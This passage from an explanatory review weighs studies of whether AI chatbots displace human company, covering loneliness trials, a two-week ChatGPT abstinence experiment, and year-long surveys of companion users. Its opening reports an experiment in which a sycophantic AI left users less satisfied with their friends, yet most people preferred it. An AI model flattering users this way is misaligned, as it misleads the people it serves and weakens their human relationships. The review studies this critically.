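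Participants with the sycophantic AI also had a weaker preference for asking people close to them for advice over asking the AI. This preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This difference was mostly because the AI seemed more understanding, since participants did not feel clearly less understood by other people than before (d = −0.08).

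Ibrahim and colleagues think this shrinking lead explains much of the drop in satisfaction, because people judge their friends against the AI. The data fit this explanation, but participants weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less understood. Someone who had just fallen out with a friend would feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, regardless of what the AI had said.

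"Drop" may also be the wrong word, because the published comparison is between two groups that both used AI. The researchers asked about satisfaction every week, but the people without an AI took only the first and last surveys. The comparison shows that flattery leaves people less satisfied than neutrality does, but not whether it made them less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot, since the neutral AI might have helped a little. The researchers also chose topics where flattery is risky, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Constant agreement on a harmless topic such as football would presumably do less damage.

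The effect didn't depend on how strong a person's social ties were. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Main social result |
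|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | Only rating loneliness | Less lonely right after chatting |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No difference between groups |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder chatbots | More attached, social health the same |
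| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A classmate or a journal | Only texting a classmate reduced loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier, more dinners alone |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | A neutral AI | Less satisfied with others, same time with them |

Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured the effects. De Freitas measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while the others mostly measured how people were doing after several weeks. Li found that people's mood improved after chats with Sam, but they were no less lonely after two weeks. Kirk found that warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones, but the effect faded over the month and people's social health did not improve.

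A trial's result depends just as much on its comparison group. The same caring chatbot can appear to help when compared with sitting alone, make no difference when compared with writing a one-sentence journal, and do worse than talking with a classmate. The Fang and Kirk trials mostly compared different kinds of chatbot use, so they could have found no difference even if every kind had been making people lonelier. Fréget's trial, which found harm, is the only larger one that directly compares the effects of talking to AI and ordinary life on loneliness and time with others.

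Fréget's trial was also the only one large enough to detect a very small effect. If a month of personal conversations with AI increases loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, Guingrich and Graziano's trial, with about 78 people in each group, would have missed it more than nine times out of ten. The effect would have to be about 0.45 standard deviations for that trial to have a good chance of detecting it. Fang's trial had around 330 people in each topic group, so it would usually have missed effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. The lack of a clear difference in these two trials therefore doesn't contradict the increase in loneliness in Fréget's.

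The chatbot's style seems to affect how people feel about the chatbot more than how they get on with other people. De Freitas's caring companion made people feel heard, and Kirk's warm one made them attached. The vector Kirk used to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, which on Ibrahim's account should have left people who used the warm versions less satisfied with their friends. Kirk found no effect on social health, but the questionnaires measured loneliness and the number of friends and relatives people could turn to, so they could have missed a slight drop in satisfaction with friends.

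Participants in all of these trials chatted very little compared with people who are attached to a companion. Fifteen minutes a day for seven days comes to an hour and three quarters. Guingrich and Graziano's minimum was three and a half hours in total, and Kirk's participants talked for at most about that long. The heavy users in Manoli's survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbots, and some people have kept that up for years. Over that time, small effects might add up, or they might fade, as the appeal of Kirk's warm chatbots did.

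People who choose a companion differ from people who are told to use one. Phang and colleagues expect that assigning topics and voices weakened any emotional effect, since most emotional use is voluntary. The full title of the second paper from their trial describes AI emotional support as "better only when chosen", but adds that it "shifts preferences even when it is not". A lonely person who seeks out a chatbot may get more comfort from it than someone paid $20 an hour to chat, and may also be more likely to let it replace a friend. Li's senior colleague Elizabeth Dunn points out that students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might help an isolated older adult more.

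### Empathy in the trials

None of these trials measured empathy for other people or theory of mind as a main outcome. Li's team examined how much empathy students expressed, but only in messages to their assigned partner. Ibrahim's team measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, and found no difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01). Their separate experiment on perspective-taking, described earlier, lasted only one conversation. Guingrich and Graziano had participants rate their own social competence on the first and last days, but none of their hypotheses concerned it.

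Fréget's result is the most relevant to empathy, because someone who eats alone more often has fewer occasions to empathize. A trial could also easily test whether that person is any worse at empathizing when they do see a friend, which is a separate question. Kirk had about 1,000 people discussing each kind of topic, enough to detect a difference of around 0.13 standard deviations between the groups. Showing everyone a few short films of people describing a bad week, at the start and end of the trial, would have tested their empathic accuracy in perhaps 20 minutes.

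## Taking AI away and following users for a year: does AI replace human company?

The trials in the previous section mostly gave a chatbot to people who hadn't been using one as a companion. Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it, or survey users again months later without intervening. Both methods can test for social displacement, in which AI replaces human company.

### Displacement and its rivals

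Whether AI displaces human company depends on what users would do without it. If Ben talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening, that hour replaces human company only if he would otherwise have spent some of it with people.

AI can also displace human company even when people hardly spend any time using it. Suppose Ben wants to make Ana's lentil soup and asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling her. Ana would have explained the soup in two minutes and then talked about her week for another twenty.

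The main alternatives to the idea that AI replaces human company are versions of the supplement and compensation views. On the supplement view, AI adds to human contact by saving people time or giving them the confidence to talk to someone. On the compensation view, people turn to AI because they already lack company.

| View | If people give up AI | If researchers follow users for a year |
|---|---|---|
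| Displacement | They see more of other people | Heavier use comes before a fall in contact |
| Supplement | They see other people as much as before, or less | Heavier use comes before steady or rising contact |
| Compensation | They see other people about as much, and may feel lonelier | A lack of company comes before heavier use |

A person might turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and then put off making friends, so compensation and displacement can both occur in the same person.

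### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell more among people who gave up AI for 14 days than among those who gave it up for one day (β = −0.10). The 14-day group's in-person contact also became more frequent (β = 0.18), and they reported more social support. If the two groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The uncertainty range for the loneliness effect is roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be very close to zero.

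The abstract also says that giving up AI increased the time people spent socializing. In the daily reports, the average difference between the groups over the two weeks could have been due to chance (p = 0.077), but it grew from day to day. The 14-day group also reported clearly more social interactions per day, and that difference grew too. If these differences had come from a burst of enthusiasm at the start, they would more likely have faded.

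These results fit displacement better than either rival. If AI had mainly been keeping people company, taking it away should have left them lonelier. If it had been freeing up time for friends, people without it should have worked longer hours and socialized less, but their working time didn't clearly change. (Many people work fixed hours, though, so they may just have got less done.)

Few of these participants seem to have used ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people lose a tool that answers their questions, but provides little evidence about what would happen if someone attached to a Replika had to give it up.

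When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 42% described an improvement and 42% described little or no change. About 9% described worse or mixed interactions. About 8% said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as getting a recipe from a relative or brainstorming with a colleague. A slightly larger share credited more free time or less time on their devices. People who gave up social media in earlier experiments also socialized more offline, so part of the benefit may come from less screen time.

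Heavy daily users of ChatGPT did not benefit more from giving it up than light users did. If every hour with ChatGPT replaced some time with friends, the people who gave up the most hours should have gained the most. Instead, the reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had had an account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of what they do. That would fit a kind of displacement in which people get out of the habit of asking each other for things.

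Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others (β = −0.16). This estimate is larger than the first one, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that the benefit grew. The follow-up measured loneliness and AI use but not contact with other people. The 14-day group said they were using AI less than the one-day group did, although logs shared by some participants showed no clear difference in ChatGPT use.

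### How far to trust the experiment

Participants who stayed off AI for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, while those who stayed off it for one day earned $5.71. This difference probably explains why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

Unequal dropout could bias the result either way. If the most sociable people in the one-day group dropped out because the survey paid so little, the remaining people would be lonelier, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. If the loneliest people left instead, the benefit would look too small. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences that researchers have measured.

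The money is less of a worry. Participants presumably received the bonus after the two weeks, so it can't have paid for many social outings during them, though it could have affected the follow-up. If the prospect of $80 had put people in a better mood, their ratings of emotional state should have improved, but these did not clearly change.

A bigger problem is that participants knew whether they had given up AI, and many could probably guess why the researchers kept asking about their friends. They reported their own loneliness and social contact, so some may have described the improvement they thought they were supposed to see. Researchers can't hide from participants that they have lost access to ChatGPT, but they can measure social contact in a way that is harder to fake. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, studies conversation by having people carry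 small recorders that capture random snippets of their day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. With these recorders, the researchers could have checked whether participants really talked to other people more.

Of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% stayed off AI completely. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone, but apparently not the use of other assistants on phones. Cheating would tend to make the effect look smaller, since it makes the groups more alike.

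The researchers preregistered the study but later changed the main analysis from a comparison at the end of the two weeks to one that used all the surveys. They report that the original kind of analysis gave estimates of similar size. OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant but had no role in the study, and the result is unlikely to bring the company good publicity.

The experiment, which took AI away, is more convincing because Fréget and colleagues found the opposite effect when they added it. People they asked to talk to AI daily became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. The two trials have partly different weaknesses. Participants had to add a daily task in France and drop a habit in the US, so the effort of taking part can't easily explain both results.

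### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

An experiment can show how AI affects people, but not what leads them to use it. Folk and Dunn (2026) studied both in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by surveying adults in four countries every four months for a year. At each survey, 26% to 30% of people had recently used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions and seeking companionship. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

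People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk describes both effects as small and about the same size, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. He prefers not to call this a "spiral", since something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

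The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and social connection with a broader measure. Isolation and low connection both predicted more chatbot use later. Chatbot use predicted more isolation later but did not clearly predict lower connection, so the evidence that chatbots lead to loneliness depends on one question. The analyses were also exploratory, which makes chance findings more likely.

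Dunn's explanation, which is plausible, is that feelings of isolation come and go, whereas social connection is closer to a stable part of someone's self-image, so a few months with a chatbot are unlikely to change it much. But a single question is also noisier than a full scale, and a real effect on people's social lives should eventually show up in the broader measure.

The link from loneliness to chatbot use supports the compensation view, but the finding on breakups doesn't. People who had been through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later, yet they didn't use chatbots more. If a lack of company leads people to use AI, losing a partner should be one of the clearest cases. They may have turned to their friends instead, or too few people in the study may have broken up for a small rise in chatbot use to be visible.

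Folk thinks the results are consistent with people talking to AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". But both of the study's outcomes measure how connected people feel, not how often they see other people.

### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* asked about time with people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed them again about a year later, when 439 replied. Of those, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The rest tended to use them much as they had before, and people who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to confide in them and treat them as companions a year later.

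At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and less time in person was associated with lower well-being. The pattern was similar for people who confided more in the chatbots or used them more for companionship. These results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company.

But how much people used chatbots at the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later (β = −0.03, which could easily be chance). The paper instead reports an indirect effect, in which early use leads to later use and later use goes with lower well-being. Only the first step compares one survey with the other, and it shows that people who used Character.AI more at the start tended to keep using it more. The second step compares chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, as a one-off study would.

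The step through human contact has the same problem, and the researchers also asked about in-person time only at the second survey. Suppose Ben reports then that he chats for two hours a day, sees people for less than half an hour and feels low. Perhaps the chatbot crowded out his friends and he became unhappy. Perhaps he fell out with his friends in the spring, felt miserable and started chatting more. Or he may have worked night shifts all year and rarely seen anyone. The model accounts for how he felt a year earlier, which helps rule out the possibility that he was always unhappy, but there is no data on whether he saw more people then.

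Researchers would need at least three surveys, each covering chatbot use, human contact and well-being, to check whether a rise in use comes before a fall in contact, and whether that fall comes before a fall in well-being. Even then, an unmeasured event could have caused all three changes.

The researchers tested how much timing mattered by replacing people's reported use at the second survey with simulated values for use partway through the year. The link with well-being stayed negative, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link weakened as the simulated values got closer to use at the start. We would expect this weakening if lower well-being accompanies current use more than it follows from use a year earlier.

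The abstract also overstates the role of in-person contact, saying that lower contact "mainly" explains the association between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the association. The part explained by contact is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, and the rest is −0.06. The −0.06 fell just short of statistical significance, but that doesn't make it zero. Among the 331 people who still used the chatbots, the part not explained by contact was −0.11 and clearly different from zero.

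Dropout is a concern here as well. Most of those who didn't reply had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Happier people were less likely to return, and so were intensive users, the group the debate is mostly about. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, which again can't account for differences they didn't measure. They also measured time in person only roughly, in bands that went up to "more than 3 hours per day". Someone who works in a busy shop would choose that band every time, even if they rarely saw friends.

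### Before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the language of people's Reddit posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. Most people don't answer surveys about their mood before they get a companion, but some have years of Reddit posts that researchers can use instead. The sample was 1,984 people who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep".

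The study compared the Replika users with three sets of Reddit users, drawn from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants, and general forums about films and cute animals. These users were matched to the Replika users on how often they posted, what words they used, and how often their posts suggested loneliness or other distress, as judged by software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch.

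Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased in Replika users' posts relative to all three comparison groups. The paper's estimate of the relative increase in loneliness is 63% to 106%, which is about half a percentage point in absolute terms, or roughly one extra lonely post in every 200. Signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, which is worrying even though the increase is small.

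The cause of these differences is much less certain. In the table of results, signs of loneliness appear to have hardly changed among Replika users but fallen in the comparison groups. Matching alone could produce this pattern. Film fans don't usually write much about being lonely, so matching a lonely Replika user requires a film fan who was having a bad year. By the next year that person will probably have recovered, and the Replika user will seem to have got worse by comparison, even if Replika had no effect.

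People may also start posting about Replika because something has just gone wrong. A bereavement in the same month would make the following year's posts sadder, and matching on the previous year can't account for that. This is a particular problem for this sample because its posts date from January 2023 onwards, just before the February update that upset many Replika users. Some of the distress could come from losing a companion, or from changes to it, more than from having one.

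The posts are also weak evidence about contact with people. After joining a Replika forum, users wrote more about relationships. They also replied to others slightly less, relative to how much they posted, than two of the three comparison groups did. Neither result measures how often they saw people offline.

Yuan and colleagues therefore also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. One woman, as the displacement claim predicts, no longer saw much need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". When she tried to go out more, she would end up in bed chatting with it. Another user, a man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, instead tried out what he wanted to say on a chatbot character who resembled her. This helped him get his thoughts in order.

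Some interviewees mentioned stigma, which could also reduce human contact. One said most people reacted badly when she told them about AI chatbots. Someone who expects that reaction may avoid the subject, or avoid friends who might bring it up, even if the chatbot takes up little of their time.

In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that "over time, people stop reaching out". Some of the interviews match that description, but the Reddit data can't show whether it happens, and 18 volunteers can't show how common it is. The university also says the study doesn't definitively answer whether relying on AI for emotional support is helpful or harmful.

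### People with little company to lose

AI can displace human company only for people who have some. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older people in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Among the companionship users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. In New York, nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a pilot program reported a decline in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. The Guangzhou survey was done only once, and a pilot without a comparison group can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of having someone check in. Still, both results fit the compensation view's prediction for people who would otherwise be alone.

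Results for younger people are more mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Chatbots might comfort shy students in the short term but make it slightly harder for them to talk to classmates later. The same pattern could also appear if students who are becoming anxious look for support that doesn't involve people.

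People were also talking to each other less before ChatGPT. Pfeifer combined recordings of more than 2,000 people from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or about 28% in total. Chatbots can't have caused this decline because they arrived later, when many people already had fewer conversations to replace and typing to someone on a screen felt normal.

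The best evidence for the supplement view comes from an experiment that Dunn ran with other colleagues. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They didn't rate it any worse than the others did, even though the chatbot had probably been nicer than the real person. Dunn thinks AI mostly helps people work out how to begin. Here it led to human contact that might not have happened, but the researchers had told people to use it for that purpose, and someone who complains to a chatbot about Ana every night isn't necessarily preparing to talk to her.

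### How much company AI replaces

| Evidence | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, random assignment | Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Zhao and colleagues, random assignment | Two weeks without AI increased in-person contact | 0.18 standard deviations |
| Folk and Dunn, four surveys | Social chatbot use and isolation each predicted the other | Small in both directions |
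| *Living with AI Companions*, second survey | Intensive users spent less time with people | β = −0.17 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Reddit posts | More signs of loneliness than in comparison groups | About 0.5 percentage points |

The effects are small, and the better-controlled estimates are no larger than the rest. On a typical loneliness questionnaire, 0.10 standard deviations is about 3% or 4% of the average score. In the trial that paired first-year students, texting a classmate for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different people, but it suggests that a lonely student would gain more from making one new acquaintance than from giving up ChatGPT.

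The small average changes in Zhao's study could hide large differences between people. Most participants could have changed very little while a few started seeing friends every day. The answers about social interactions suggest something like this, since as many people noticed little or no change as noticed an improvement.

The evidence supports a modest displacement claim, that AI replaces some of the exchanges people would otherwise have with each other, even when they use it for recipes and work. The experiments support this better than the year-long surveys do, because only the experiments can rule out the possibility that lonely people simply use more AI. The surveys suggest that lonely people do also use more AI, so compensation for loneliness partly explains who uses chatbots socially, even if displacement explains some of what happens to them afterwards.

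The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that AI generally replaces human company, leaving typical users with few people in their lives. It also doesn't support the full loss-of-practice argument, which also assumes that empathy fades when people have slightly fewer conversations, because none of these studies tested that assumption.

The size of the effect is unknown for people who are deeply attached to an AI companion. They may have more to gain from time with others than someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets, but they would also lose something they love. Taking their companions away at random for an experiment would be hard to justify, given how many users grieved when Replika changed. But companies sometimes shut companions down, usually with some notice. Researchers could ask users how often they see their friends before a shutdown and again a few months after it.
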